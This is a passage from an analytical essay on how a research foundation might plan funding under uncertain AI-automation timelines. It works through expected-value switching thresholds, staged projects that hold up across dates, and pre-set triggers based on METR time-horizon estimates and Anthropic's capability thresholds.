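In the original example, if the foundation funds quick research and automation comes late, it has acted too early and gets 4 instead of 12, a loss of 8. If it funds slow research and automation comes early, it has acted too late and loses 10. The threshold for switching is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, which is 8/18, or 44%.

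Different values move the threshold a long way:

| Value of quick research | Loss from acting too early | Loss from acting too late | Switch to quick research above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if early, 4 if late | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 20 if early, 4 if late | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 10 if early, 0 if late | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 2 if early, 4 if late | 8 | 2 | 80% |

If quick research is worth 20 when automation comes early, the foundation should choose it before seeing any trend, when the probability of early automation is 35%. Only a slow trend would then change the choice, by lowering p to 15% or 21%, depending on which pair of probabilities the foundation uses. If quick results become worthless when automation comes late, even the 52% from the strong reading of the trend isn't high enough to justify switching to quick research.

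The last row describes a foundation that expects early automation to go badly whatever it funds. Mowshowitz says he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. Someone who accepts that might reasonably fund work for the later world, where the money can still help, even if they think the early world is quite likely. Mowshowitz concludes instead that people need more time, and funding efforts to slow development would be a third option for the foundation. Its value would depend on whether those efforts could succeed within two years, which can't be inferred from METR's trend.

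### Plans that work on more than one timeline

Forecasts can change faster than projects can. In a single revision in November 2026, Lifland moved his median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. A foundation that had started a five-year project based on his August forecast would have been three months into it.

Robust planning means choosing an option that does tolerably well across all plausible automation dates. Suppose the foundation finds a staged project, which publishes usable results after 18 months and then continues. The project is worth 7 if automation comes early and 8 if automation comes late. In either case, one of the original projects would have been worth more.

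The staged project nevertheless has the highest expected value when p is between 36% and 57%. That range includes 42%, 49% and 52%, so the foundation no longer has to decide which reading of the trend is right. The staged project also limits the damage from a wrong guess, since it falls short of the best choice by at most 4, compared with 8 for quick research and 10 for slow research.

If automation within two years really has only a 5% chance, this protection means choosing a staged project worth about 8 over slow research worth 11.4. A planner who looks only at the worst shortfall ignores probabilities, so one very unlikely scenario can determine the whole plan. The plan is also robust only across the scenarios the planner considered. In this example, "late" covers both three years and thirty, which might call for quite different research.

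Mowshowitz argues that a good plan should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He reasons that when progress accelerates, a small difference in the acceleration can change the dates dramatically.

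Slow research on its own fails his first test because it is worthless if automation comes early. The staged project and the mixed budget pass both tests. But it makes more sense to require this of a whole field than of every grant. If other funders already pay for enough quick research, this foundation may do the most good by backing a slow project that would be useless in 2027. The foundation also can't use his two tests to decide how much to spend on each timeline. It still needs to estimate how likely each one is, and METR's trend is one of the few things that can inform that estimate.

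### Triggers set in advance

The foundation could also begin the slow project and announce that it will switch to quick research if a measurement passes a certain level. Such a trigger makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away and spares the foundation from reopening the question whenever a new model comes out.

A good trigger has to distinguish early automation from late automation. The foundation needs a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to raise its probability of early automation from 35% to 44%. So if the measurement has a 50% chance of passing the trigger when automation is early, it should have less than a 34% chance when automation is late. A higher trigger usually distinguishes the two cases better, but it leaves less time to act.

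Noise causes false alarms. Suppose the trigger is a 50% horizon of 24 hours and the best model's true horizon is 16 hours. If METR's 95% interval extends a factor of two in each direction, its estimate will exceed 24 hours about 13% of the time. If four models had that same true horizon and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 42%. The models are tested on the same tasks, so their errors are partly correlated and the real chance would be lower. The foundation could wait for a second model to confirm the result, but a four-month wait would take a sixth of its two years.

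The foundation must also settle in advance how to calculate the estimate its trigger depends on. Understanding AI points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. That estimate would have set off a trigger of ten hours, but the analysis that gave all models the same slope put it at about eight hours and 20 minutes, which would not have. METR may also publish no estimate when models outgrow the tasks, so the rule needs a date on which the foundation reviews its choice even if the trigger hasn't gone off.

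Triggers written in words leave even more room for disagreement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for faster research when the company had said only that it might do so soon. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold. In the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised that the company would report where it stands against its policy. An outside evaluator could make that judgment more credible, but only with access to the underlying data, and Mother Jones notes that the company still decides whether to grant it.

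A plan that uses a trigger still needs a forecast. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. It has to start that work earlier, so it has to estimate when it will reach the threshold. If the preparations take nine months and start only when the trigger goes off, six months before automation, they will finish three months late even though the trigger worked as intended.
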